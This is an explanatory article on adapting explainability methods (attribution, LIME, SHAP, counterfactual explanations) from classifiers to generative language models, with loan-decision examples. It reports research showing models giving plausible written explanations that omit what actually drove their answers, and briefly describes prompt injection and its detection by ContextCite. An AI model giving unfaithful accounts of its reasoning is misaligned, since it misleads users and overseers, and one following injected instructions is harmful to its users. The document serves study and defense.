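# How explanation methods must change when models are generative and conversational

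## Explanations for classifiers and what changes when a model writes text

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most of its standard methods were developed when the typical system was a classifier, a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam", usually with a score for each label. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text instead. Researchers have been working out which of the older methods still work for LLMs and what could replace the ones that don't.

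### Three ways to explain a refused loan

Consumer credit is a good first example because the decision is simple and the applicant wants to know the reason for it. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) simulated a lender using records from Lending Club, a peer lending platform. They used 70% of a set of 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest to train a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The model estimates an applicant's chance of default from twelve inputs, including the loan amount, monthly instalment, annual income, credit score and length of credit history. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance is above 23%, including one applicant who asked for $28,000.

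A developer who wants to explain the refusal can remove facts one at a time and watch the score. Many models can't run with a blank, so "removing" the loan amount usually means replacing it with the average amount. If $x$ is the application and $x_{-i}$ is the same application with fact $i$ set to its average, the attribution for that fact is

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

where $f$ is the estimated chance of default. A large positive number marks a fact that pushed the applicant towards refusal. Methods that give each part of the input a number in this way go by the name of feature attribution.

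For neural networks, developers often use gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input, because one backward pass through the network computes them all. Gradients describe only the effects of very small changes. They explain little about a logistic regression because they equal the model's fixed weights multiplied by a common factor, so every applicant would get the same ranking of reasons. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a refinement called integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

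Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different route with a method called LIME. It generates a few thousand altered copies of the input, collects the model's score for each, and fits a much simpler model $g$ to those scores, with the most weight on copies that resemble the original. In symbols, LIME picks the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

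Here $f(z)$ is the model's score for the altered copy $z$, and $z'$ is that copy written as a list of components present or absent. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks with distance from the original, and $\Omega(g)$ limits the simple model's complexity, in practice by capping the number of features it may use. The result is a local surrogate, which imitates the big model only near this case. The reader sees a short list of weights. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model has diagnosed a patient with flu. "Sneeze" and "headache" count towards the diagnosis, "no fatigue" counts against it, and the doctor can judge whether those are good reasons.

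SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), also treats the explanation as a small model, a sum with one contribution per feature. It calculates the contributions with a rule from game theory, under which it starts from an average applicant, puts in the real facts one at a time, and records how much each changes the score. Because facts interact, each fact's effect depends on when it is added, so SHAP averages the effect over every possible order. Twelve facts can be added in about 479 million orders, so the software samples orders rather than using them all.

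SHAP ranked the loan amount first for the $28,000 applicant and for three others whom the lender refused. This ranking doesn't tell the applicant whether a smaller loan or a higher income would have been enough, or whether both were needed. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that the problem lies in the weights themselves, not in how they are presented. For another of the four applicants, they let only the loan amount and the income vary. Bringing either one to the average would have won approval, and SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5. They then made the lender stricter by lowering its cut-off by 2.5 percentage points, so that the applicant had to change both. The weights stayed at 0.5 because the average over orders is the same in both cases, even though the applicant needs different advice.

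As Fernández-Loría and colleagues use the term, a counterfactual explanation is a set of facts for which changing all of them to their replacement values would reverse the decision, but changing only some of them would not. The $28,000 applicant has six such explanations. One is the loan amount alone, which is $16,122 above average. Another is income together with length of credit history. If neither had been below average, the lender would have approved the full sum. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss using such explanations to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

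European law has moved in the same direction. An Austrian mobile operator turned a customer away after an automated credit check. The ruling, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), requires an explanation that lets the person understand and challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, the court thought it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is effectively a counterfactual explanation.

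Counterfactual explanations still depend on which values replace the applicant's own, a choice the applicant never sees. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced each fact with the value typical of similar, successful applicants instead of the overall average, the loan amount was no longer a reason for the decision, because it was only $123 higher than expected for such a person. The only remaining explanation was an income $32,568 lower than expected. The model and the decision were the same, but the applicant would have received different advice.

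### What the loan model makes easy

All these methods rely on the same simplifying conditions. The loan model returns one number, which is always the same for the same application. Its input is a short list of facts that a developer can change separately, and that list contains all the information specific to the case. The applicant receives the explanation once, and the exchange ends there.

Even in this example, some facts depend on others, though the methods treat them as separate. At a fixed rate over a fixed term, the loan amount determines the monthly instalment. The simplest counterfactual above lowers the amount but not the instalment, so it describes a loan that nobody could take out. A careful reader can catch this kind of error among twelve facts, but is less likely to catch it in a prompt of several pages.

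### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the draw produces a marker that ends the reply. The probability of a whole reply $y$ of $M$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

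$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} p(y_m \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1})$$

Each step of text generation is a classification, as Zhao and colleagues point out, with the vocabulary as the set of labels. Classical explanation methods therefore apply to an LLM one token at a time, but hardly anyone wants to know why a model chose a single token such as "the".

### Where the conveniences run out

Suppose the lender now gives the same application to an LLM and asks for a recommendation with reasons. The output is text, so there is no single number to explain. An explanation could target the probability of the reply instead, but that is the probability of one exact wording. If every token in a 100-token reply had a 90% chance, the model would produce that exact reply only about once in 38,000 tries. The rest of the probability is spread over other wordings, many of which mean the same thing. *Usable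 XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model summarizing a film review, which might write "it is a positive review" or "the audience thinks the movie is great". Deleting a word from the prompt can make the first sentence less likely and the second more likely without changing the judgement, and a removal method would record the deleted word as important. Local surrogates are also harder to build, because a weighted sum can imitate a score, but few models that are simple enough to read can imitate the writing of paragraphs.

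An LLM's outputs also may not be repeatable. For a classifier, a counterfactual shows what would have to change for the result to change. For an LLM, running the same prompt again can be enough to change the result, as Goethals, Provost and Sedoc observe in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026). An explanation therefore has to address how often an outcome occurs, and an explanation of one run may not fit the next.

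The input has changed too. A prompt can contain an applicant's letters, the bank's lending policy and a spreadsheet, and its meaning depends on order. For text, LIME usually records only whether each word is present, so it can't distinguish "approve unless the income is false" from "the income is false unless approve". *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that changes to spacing, capitals or punctuation, even removing a comma, can alter an LLM's answer. So when a developer deletes a phrase and the answer changes, the cause may be the missing information or just the odd-looking sentence left behind.

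Some of what shapes an LLM's answer comes from its training rather than the prompt. An LLM can name the capital of France from a prompt that doesn't mention Paris. A logistic regression also keeps something from its training, but only twelve weights and a constant, and it has nothing to work on without an application. This is a problem for removal methods. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that models still label a text as positive or negative after researchers delete every word that expresses a feeling. An attribution method will still distribute its scores over the remaining words, and those scores don't show that the answer came from elsewhere.

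The last change partly helps the user. In a chat, a loan applicant can ask what would happen with a smaller loan or object that the stated income is out of date, neither of which is possible with a list of SHAP weights. Much of XAI has not yet made use of this. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes explanations as still largely one-way: users see a rationale, but their corrections seldom lead to a change they can inspect in what the system does next. A chat window alone doesn't solve this problem, though it does let users ask the model for its own explanation, which the model will nearly always give.

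### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people or resembles one a person would give, and faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that plausibility can hide a lack of faithfulness.

Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which Turpin and others gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a few solved examples. The researchers had ordered the options in those examples so that the right answer was always (A). This pattern influenced the models' answers, but the models' written explanations didn't mention it. Those explanations could look sensible, so a reader might find little wrong with one and still not learn why the model chose (A).

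An explanation can also look absurd but describe the model correctly, and this case can be more useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one message gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, but it correctly described how the classifier worked. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation showed that the classifier would have failed on other data.

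LIME fits a simple surrogate model to the original model's scores on altered inputs and takes its weights from the surrogate, so a developer can measure how closely the surrogate matches those scores. This check guards against one kind of unfaithfulness, but it doesn't remove the problems with wording and stored knowledge. When an LLM writes a sentence about its own reasons, no comparable procedure connects the sentence to the model's computation. The sentence may be true, but its fluency isn't evidence of whether it is.

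### One map of the responses

Wu and colleagues broadly survey research on these problems. They argue that XAI has neglected its "last mile", the step from having an explanation to using it. They define usable XAI as both using explanations to improve LLMs and other AI systems and using LLMs to improve explanations. They describe seven strategies for the first and three for the second.

| Direction | Strategy | What it involves | Mainly for |
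|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations improve LLMs | Attribution | Tracing an answer to parts of the prompt in order to find faults | Developers |
| | Model components | Working out what the parts of the network do, then editing or pruning them | Developers |
| | Training samples | Finding the training documents behind an answer | Developers |
| | Trustworthiness | Looking inside the model for sources of bias, toxicity, falsehood, privacy leaks and security flaws | Developers |
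| | Explainable prompting | Getting the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer | Both |
| | Knowledge-augmented prompting | Retrieving documents and adding them to the prompt | Both |
| | Data augmentation | Using explanations to produce better training examples | Developers |
| LLMs improve explanations | User-friendly explanation | Turning scores, code or model behaviour into plain language | End users |
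| | Interpretable design | Using an LLM to suggest readable concepts or subtasks from which to build a system | Developers |
| | Emulating people | Using an LLM in place of human annotators and judges of explanations | Developers |

Several of these have no counterpart in the loan example. In work on model components that Wu and colleagues review, researchers found an internal feature associated with DNA. When they forced it to be active, a model that had been continuing a list of numbers switched to strings of A, G and C. For training samples, Wu and colleagues ran their own test. They fine-tuned models on scientific abstracts, had them complete the opening sentences of some of those abstracts, and looked for the source by estimating each training document's influence. With the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, the right abstract ranked in the top five 78% of the time. These methods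 address stored knowledge directly because they look for the origin of an answer in the network or its training data, not only in the prompt. They also need access to the network, which a bank's customer does not have.

As the last column of the table shows, only three of the ten strategies show anything to the person who asked the question. Explainable prompting gives that person a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Knowledge-augmented prompting provides documents to compare with the answer. User-friendly explanation uses ordinary sentences in place of the numbers a developer would see. For the other seven, "usable" means usable by the people who build or repair the system, and the public benefits indirectly if the repairs work.

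This seems inconsistent with the survey's own criticism that XAI tools ignore people without technical training, but there is a reason for it. Wu and colleagues consider the plain-language explanations from prompting an LLM less reliable than numerical methods with good theoretical foundations. The explanations most people can read therefore have the weakest guarantee of faithfulness. None of the ten strategies centres on users asking their own questions either, although this is the one way LLMs clearly offer them more than classifiers did.

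Five proposals respond more directly to what users need. One extends feature attribution from a single label to a whole generated passage, so a reader can see which parts of the prompt influenced the answer. Goethals and colleagues adapt counterfactuals by looking for prompt changes that make a characteristic of the output, such as toxicity, less likely. Herrewijnen and colleagues would have LLMs explain in words both their own answers and the results of other explanation tools, and would judge these explanations by whether they help people decide and act. A more ambitious proposal treats explanation as teaching, spread over many turns of conversation and adapted to what the user has not yet understood. The fifth helps users check the answer instead of explaining the mechanism to them.

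## Adapting feature attribution to generated text

One large advantage of feature attribution over asking a model for its reasons is that it doesn't rely on the model's own explanation. If a method ranks an input sentence as most important, anyone who can run the model can delete that sentence and check whether the answer changes.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding which earlier steps each later step depends on in a model's written reasoning. The researchers' own method deletes each step in turn and measures how much less likely the later steps become. The other asks the model itself to rank the earlier steps by importance. The researchers tested both methods on four models by removing the steps each method ranked highest. On school mathematics problems, removing the deletion method's top steps lowered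 the later steps' log probability about 1.8 to 2.5 times as much as removing the models' own top picks. The test favors the deletion method because both work by removing steps, but the gap is wide.

Attribution looks for the text that caused a statement, whereas the citations that many chatbots add to their answers point to text that supports it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a fact in a document and writes something false. A search for support may find nothing, because nothing in the document supports the false statement, but attribution can still find the sentence that the model misread.

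### Scoring every word against every word

The most direct way to adapt attribution is to treat a reply of $M$ words as $M$ classifications. For each input word $n$ and output word $m$, the developer computes a score $a_{n,m}$ with one of the classifier methods. The scores form a grid with a row for each input word and a column for each output word. Wu and colleagues show such a grid for a question about the president of France in 1250, where the model correctly replied that there was none. The words "There was no" depended mostly on "Who" and "president", and the closing "in 1250" depended on the date in the question. The grid is plausible because it matches how a person would read the exchange, but that doesn't establish that it is faithful.

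Most readers want one score per input word, which requires combining the scores in each row. A simple average is misleading because the columns aren't on the same scale. Wu and colleagues report that scores for function words such as "the" and "is" are often much larger than scores for nouns and verbs, so an average of raw scores would mostly explain why the reply contains "the".

To prevent this, the developer normalises each column before combining them. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues rescale the scores so that the most influential input word for each output word gets a 10:

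$$\tilde a_{n,m} = 10 \times \frac{a_{n,m}}{\max_{n'} a_{n',m}}$$

They set scores of 2 or less to zero, to remove noise, and combine what remains in each row with

$$a_n = \frac{\sum_m \tilde a_{n,m}}{\left(\sum_m \tilde a_{n,m}^{\,5}\right)^{1/5}}$$

This formula gives a higher score to an input word whose influence is spread over the reply. An input word that scores 10 for one output word and nothing elsewhere gets a final score of 1, while one that scores 5 for each of four output words gets about 3. A plain average would also favour the second word, but its score would be only twice the first word's. The choice of formula affects the ranking, and a reader who sees only highlighted words cannot tell which formula the developer used.

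The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. Wu and colleagues compare the methods by the number of forward passes, in which the model processes a text once, and backward passes, which compute gradients. The counts below are approximate, for $N$ input words and $M$ output words.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Masking one word at a time | $N$ | none |
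| Gradient multiplied by input | 1 | $M$ |
| Integrated gradients with $S$ steps | $S$ | $S \times M$ |
| LIME with $K$ altered copies | $K$ | none |
| Exact SHAP | $2^N$ | none |

Masking takes the same number of passes however long the reply is, because one pass over the prompt and the finished reply gives the probability of every word in the reply. Gradients need a separate backward pass for each output word. For a prompt of 1,000 words, masking one word at a time takes about 1,000 passes, and exact SHAP would take about 10³⁰¹.

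### The same meaning in different words

All these scores explain one exact wording, so the problem with the film review applies to them too. Suppose a bank has an LLM read a loan applicant's letter and recommend a decision. The letter includes the sentence "I repaid my last two loans in full" and ends with the phrase "and hope you will approve it". Suppose also that the model can word a recommendation to approve in only two ways. The table gives invented probabilities for its replies.

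| Letter | "I recommend approving the loan" | "The bank should grant the loan" | Any refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Without "and hope you will approve it" | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Without "I repaid my last two loans in full" | 45% | 20% | 35% |

The model wrote "I recommend approving the loan". Deleting the polite phrase cuts the probability of that exact reply from 60% to 20%, a fall of 1.10 in log probability. Deleting the repayment record cuts it from 60% to 45%, a fall of 0.29. Attribution therefore ranks the polite phrase well above the repayment record. But the total chance of approval, across all wordings, stays at 90% without the polite phrase and drops to 65% without the repayment record, so the phrase affected how the model worded its recommendation rather than whether it recommended approval.

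Adding up the approving replies solves the problem here because there are only two, but real answers have far too many paraphrases to list. Wu and colleagues leave this as an open problem and suggest that researchers develop measures of how much two answers differ in meaning.

### Turning the whole answer into one number

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, test several such measures. They use the term "scalarizer" for any function that turns an answer into a number, and once there is a number, LIME- and SHAP-like methods can explain it. Their framework, MExGen, offers six scalarizers. The one called Log Prob is the average log probability of the words in the original answer $y$, given an altered input $x$:

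$$S(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(y_m \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1})$$

For a one-word answer, this is the same quantity that developers explain for a classifier. Computing it requires the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide, and it has the wording problem described above.

The other five need only text. After each change to the input, the model writes a new answer, and the scalarizer measures how similar it is to the original:

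- Sim converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the two lists.
- BERT does this for individual tokens and matches each one with its closest counterpart in the other answer.
- BART and SUMM use a second language model to estimate how likely the original answer would be if the new answer were the input.
- Log NLI uses a model that judges whether one statement follows from another.

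In the loan example, a good text-only scalarizer would give the polite phrase a score near zero, because the most likely reply without the phrase, "The bank should grant the loan", means the same as the original. But if the developer uses only the most likely reply, the repayment record also scores zero. The most likely reply without the record is still "I recommend approving the loan", so the score doesn't reflect the rise in refusals from 10% to 35%. Text-only scalarizers can handle paraphrase, but detecting a change in how often an outcome occurs requires repeated samples.

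The choice of scalarizer affects the resulting attributions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that Log Prob ranked the parts of the input differently from the five text-only measures. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) found that even switching between the raw scores, probabilities and log probabilities of the same output tokens changed the rankings of the prompt tokens, which had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers separate gradient methods for a single token's score, the full set of next-token probabilities and the model's uncertainty, so the developer has to choose which to explain.

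MExGen also needs fewer runs of the model for long inputs because it first scores whole paragraphs or sentences, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. Its LIME-like algorithm, C-LIME, uses about ten altered inputs for each unit of text and changes no more than three units at a time. For an article of 40 sentences and 800 words, scoring the sentences would take about 400 runs. Splitting three sentences into five phrases each would leave 52 units and take another 520 runs. Scoring all 800 words at the same rate would take 8,000. In one news summary, MExGen traced the word "motorway" to "M54", the name of a British motorway, so it can find connections that a search for matching words would miss.

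Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the framework on news summaries and on questions about short passages. They removed the highest-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP, the standard SHAP method for text, in all five combinations of model and dataset. The margin was 37% to 39% for a small summarising model but only 3% to 7% for two larger ones.

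Monteiro Paes and colleagues then showed highlighted articles to 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company. More of them thought the BERT scalarizer explained the summary better than Log Prob, by 55% to 35% when C-LIME produced the scores. They rated C-LIME above MExGen's SHAP-like method, but their ratings of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly. They had no clear preference between sentence-level highlights and finer ones. These are judgements of plausibility, because the participants couldn't see what had produced the summary. Although participants preferred BERT, Log Prob had held up best across different measures of change in the automated tests, where the researchers changed the input. They recommend Log Prob when probabilities are available.

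### Deleting sentences at random

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' ContextCite is also a descendant of LIME, but a simpler one. It covers the common case in which a model answers a question from documents in its prompt, and it works as follows:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Make a few dozen copies of the prompt, and in each one delete a random selection of sentences, about half of them on average.
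3. For each copy, compute the probability $f(v)$ that the model would give its original answer. Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is still there and 0 if not.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts this probability from the list of surviving sentences.

The formula for the last step is

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The left side converts a probability, which lies between 0 and 1, into a number without limits, which suits a weighted sum better. The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score for sentence $i$. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero.

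The penalty reduces the number of altered prompts the method needs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, even in long documents, so a few random deletions are enough to find them. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, they used 32 altered prompts for a text of 98 sentences. Deleting the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 prompts and missed some duplicates. If two sentences contain the same fact, removing either one alone may change nothing, but random deletion removes both in about a quarter of the altered prompts.

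ContextCite can also explain a single sentence of a reply, so a user can select one doubtful claim. It keeps the earlier part of the reply fixed and computes the probability of only that sentence.

ContextCite's surrogate predicts only the probability of an existing answer. It doesn't have to imitate writing, so its use doesn't necessarily conflict with Wu and colleagues' doubt that surrogates suit generated text. Sparsity also addresses much of their objection that surrogates need too many runs of the original model. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) used earlier results to decide which deletions to try next, which reduced the number of runs by up to a further 30%.

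The surrogate also predicts the effects of deleting sentences accurately. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested ContextCite on three datasets with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and found correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 between the predicted and actual effects. Wu and colleagues' doubt still applies to meaning, because ContextCite explains the probability of exact words and would make the same mistake as Log Prob in the loan example.

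Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to look for prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides an instruction in a web page or document so that a model will follow it. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. The scores also helped a model check its own answers. It was better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it saw only the top-ranked sentences than when it saw the whole text.

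### Two early tests of usefulness

Wu and colleagues had already tried something similar in two case studies with Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. In the first, Vicuna answered questions from MultiRC, a reading test in which each answer depends on several sentences of a paragraph. The researchers used attribution to select the sentences that had most influenced each answer, then trained a smaller model to judge from those sentences whether the answer was correct.

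They measured success by AUC, the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The judge scored 71.5% with the sentences selected by attribution, 63.4% with the full paragraph, and 73.1% with sentences that people had marked as relevant. The test set had only about 190 examples, so the small gap between attribution and human selection means little. Attribution's advantage over the full paragraph is larger and agrees with the ContextCite result.

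The second study tried to detect hallucinations, statements that conflict with known facts or that nobody can verify. Wu and colleagues suspected that models hallucinate when they follow the command in a prompt but neglect its subject. For instance, a model asked for a story about the fictitious "King Renoit" might retell *The Three Musketeers*. The researchers measured how much nouns, verbs and other kinds of word in the prompt influenced each reply, and trained a classifier on the results. The replies came from ChatGPT, whose gradients were not available, so they computed the influence scores with Vicuna.

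The classifier was right about 70% of the time, close to the 73% of a fact-checking tool based on the much larger GPT-4. Flagging every reply as containing a hallucination would have been more accurate than either system. About 88% of the test replies contained one, judging by a random guesser whose flags were right 88% of the time. The attribution scores also describe how Vicuna responded to ChatGPT's text, so they can't explain why ChatGPT wrote it.

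### Models that reason before they answer

Since these studies, models that write long chains of thought have created a new problem for attribution, because credit for an output is now split between the prompt and the model's own earlier words. Nguyen measured this split for short answers to 120 factual questions. The model's earlier words received 29% of the total attribution and the question 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens.

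These scores correctly identify what made the next token predictable. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but its meaning comes from "black". Nguyen calls it the "self-attribution fallacy" to conclude from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered. For short answers, he proposes holding the earlier output fixed and scoring only the prompt. This changed nearly half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens.

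Holding the output fixed helps less when the model has reasoned at length, because facts from the prompt reach the answer through the reasoning. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* with a task in which a model had to find several items scattered through a long text. As the model reasoned for longer, the reasoning's share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. When the model answered directly, 26% of the input tokens containing the needed information were in the top tenth of input tokens by attribution score, but fewer than 10% were when the model reasoned first.

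Their method, FlashTrace, works backwards in stages. It first scores everything that came before the answer, including the reasoning. It then takes the reasoning tokens as the new thing to explain, weighted by the scores they have just received, and traces them back to the prompt. With one such extra stage, the final score for the input tokens is

$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho\, w^{(1)}$$

where $w^{(0)}$ is their direct influence on the answer, $\rho$ is the share of the answer's attribution that went to the reasoning, and $w^{(1)}$ is their influence on that reasoning. If the reasoning took 90% of the credit, this step passes that 90% back through the reasoning, and whatever lands on the prompt counts towards the final score.

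Earlier methods would have to repeat their calculation for each token being explained. FlashTrace first adds up the model's attention weights over the whole passage, so it needs only one calculation. For 5,000 tokens, this took under 20 seconds, compared with 38 minutes for the fastest alternative. The improvement in accuracy depends on the task. On puzzles that required following a chain of variables, FlashTrace found 51% to 76% of the key tokens, while no other method found more than 26%. It was only slightly better than the alternatives on competition mathematics, and in the hardest retrieval test it found under 8%. Unlike a deletion method, it needs access to the network's internals.

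Several other groups also trace influence through the model's own text. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, link each generated passage to the prompt and all earlier passages, then add up the influence along every path. This improved faithfulness by up to 40% on average. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies step-by-step tracing to conversations in which a model uses tools over many turns. On one benchmark, ordinary attribution found 18% of the turns that had supplied the information, while tracing found 87%. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the approach to prompts that contain images.

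### What the model already knows

Tracing assumes that the information came from the prompt, but it may also have come from training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected attribution to reveal such cases, because a statement from memory would not depend on any sentence in the documents. Trinh and colleagues examined cases where the same fact is in both the prompt and the training data. In their example, a line in a manual correctly states that a command works in an older version of pandas, a software library. The model already learned this in training, so deleting the line does not change the answer, and the line gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

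To test this, they trained models on one set of cybersecurity documents and held out a second set. They then gave the models 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with a passage that combined three extracts from each set. They applied four attribution methods, including ContextCite and *TracLLM* (2025), a method for finding the influential passages in very long inputs. Rankings changed considerably once a model had learned the material. When the researchers used the scores to work out which extracts the model already knew, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

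Whether the scores are unfaithful, as Trinh and colleagues call them, depends on what they are used to measure. If the model would have given the same answer without the sentence, a low score accurately describes the effect of deleting it, but doesn't show that the sentence is irrelevant. This distinction matters most to someone who wants to check an answer, because software that displays only the top-scoring sentences could leave out the one that confirms it.

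## Adapting counterfactual explanations to generated text

Attribution ranks the parts of a prompt by influence, but a reader can't tell from the ranking whether changing the top-ranked part would be enough to get a different answer. For the refused loan, a counterfactual explanation answered that question by giving the facts that would have reversed the decision. The question is harder to pose for an LLM, because its answer can change between runs of the same prompt.

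Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times and scored each story's sentiment with a classifier. The stories were often very negative, but some were positive. When they removed the word "horrible", the average score rose above zero, but the model still wrote many negative stories. A user who got a negative story therefore can't be sure that "horrible" was the reason, only that the word made such stories more common.

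### Four obstacles

Randomness is one of four obstacles that Goethals and colleagues identify in adapting counterfactuals from classifiers to LLMs. Another is free-text output, which lacks the definite change that a counterfactual search looks for, such as "refuse" becoming "approve". Word order is also a problem, as it is for LIME, because most counterfactual methods treat the input as an unordered set of features.

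Finally, the developer must decide what, if anything, should replace the text they remove. The lender could replace a loan amount with the average amount, but there is no average sentence to use. The developer can delete the words, replace them with a blank or substitute a paraphrase, and each choice can lead to a different explanation.

### Explaining a rate instead of an answer

Goethals and colleagues call their solution a prompt-counterfactual explanation. It applies to one characteristic of the output at a time, and works as follows:

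1. Attach a classifier that detects the characteristic, such as toxicity, in the generated text. The LLM and the classifier together take a prompt and return a label or score, much as the loan model did. A person could also do the classifier's job.
2. Choose the units to alter. These can be words, sentences, whole documents or items of personal data, and they stay in their original order.
3. Run the original prompt several times and combine the classifier's results into one number, such as the share of toxic outputs. If this number is not above a threshold set in advance, there is nothing to explain.
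4. Mask each unit in turn with underscores, which indicate to the model that something is hidden, and repeat the runs. Any unit whose masking brings the number below the threshold is an explanation by itself.
5. Try combinations of the remaining units, starting with the smallest, until the search has found enough explanations or run out of time.

If $c(y)$ is the classifier's result for an output $y$, the number for a prompt $S$ after $K$ runs is, in the simplest case, an average:

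$$R(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c(y_k), \qquad y_k \sim p(\cdot \mid S)$$

An explanation is a set of units $E$ for which $R(S \setminus E)$ falls below the threshold, where $S \setminus E$ is the prompt with those units masked. Masking only some of the units in $E$ must not be enough.

The threshold and the way of combining results depend on the developer's goal. An average suits a developer who wants dog stories to be cheerful on the whole, but one who wants very negative stories to be rare would need a different measure, and masking "horrible" might not meet the threshold on that measure.

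### How many runs it takes

The number of runs matters. Suppose a bank uses an LLM to read loan applicants' letters and write recommendations, which a classifier labels "refuse" or "approve". One letter contains the phrase "after eight months out of work". The bank runs the LLM on the letter 50 times as written and 50 times with the phrase masked.

| Letter | Refusals in 50 runs | Rate | Standard error |
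|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 35 | 70% | 6.5 points |
| Phrase masked | 22 | 44% | 7.0 points |

The standard error measures how far a rate is likely to stray from its true value by chance, and equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$ for a rate $p$. For the difference between the two rates, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{50} + \frac{0.44 \times 0.56}{50}} \approx 0.096$$

The refusal rate fell by 26 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 45 points. The bank has good evidence that the phrase makes refusal more likely, but only a rough idea of how much. If the threshold is 50%, the phrase counts as an explanation because the refusal rate fell to 44%. But the interval for that rate runs from 30% to 58%, so the model may still refuse this applicant more than half the time. With only ten runs of each version, the margin of error on the difference would grow from 19 points to 42, and a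 fall of 26 points could easily be due to chance.

The search makes chance results more likely, because it tests many units and keeps the ones that pass. Suppose a ten-word headline leads to right-leaning articles 60% of the time, whichever word the developer masks, and a word passes as an explanation if masking it produces fewer than five right-leaning articles in ten runs. Each word then has a 17% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 84%, although none has any effect. Testing each explanation again with fresh runs would remove most of the false ones.

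### Three case studies

Goethals and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, two small open models.

| Characteristic | Prompts | Units masked | Runs per version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning slant | News headlines, which the model expands into articles | Words | 10 | 5 in 10 articles |
| Toxicity | Fragments of text, some known to lead to toxic output | Words | 100 | 5 in 100 outputs |
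| Negative sentiment | Long story prompts | Sentences | 10 | Average negativity of 0 |

In the first study, the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" led both models to write right-leaning articles in eight of ten runs. Masking "RFK" reduced this to three for Llama. For OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced it to zero, but masking "to" reduced it to one. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, and "to" has no political content, so the blank itself probably affected what OLMo wrote.

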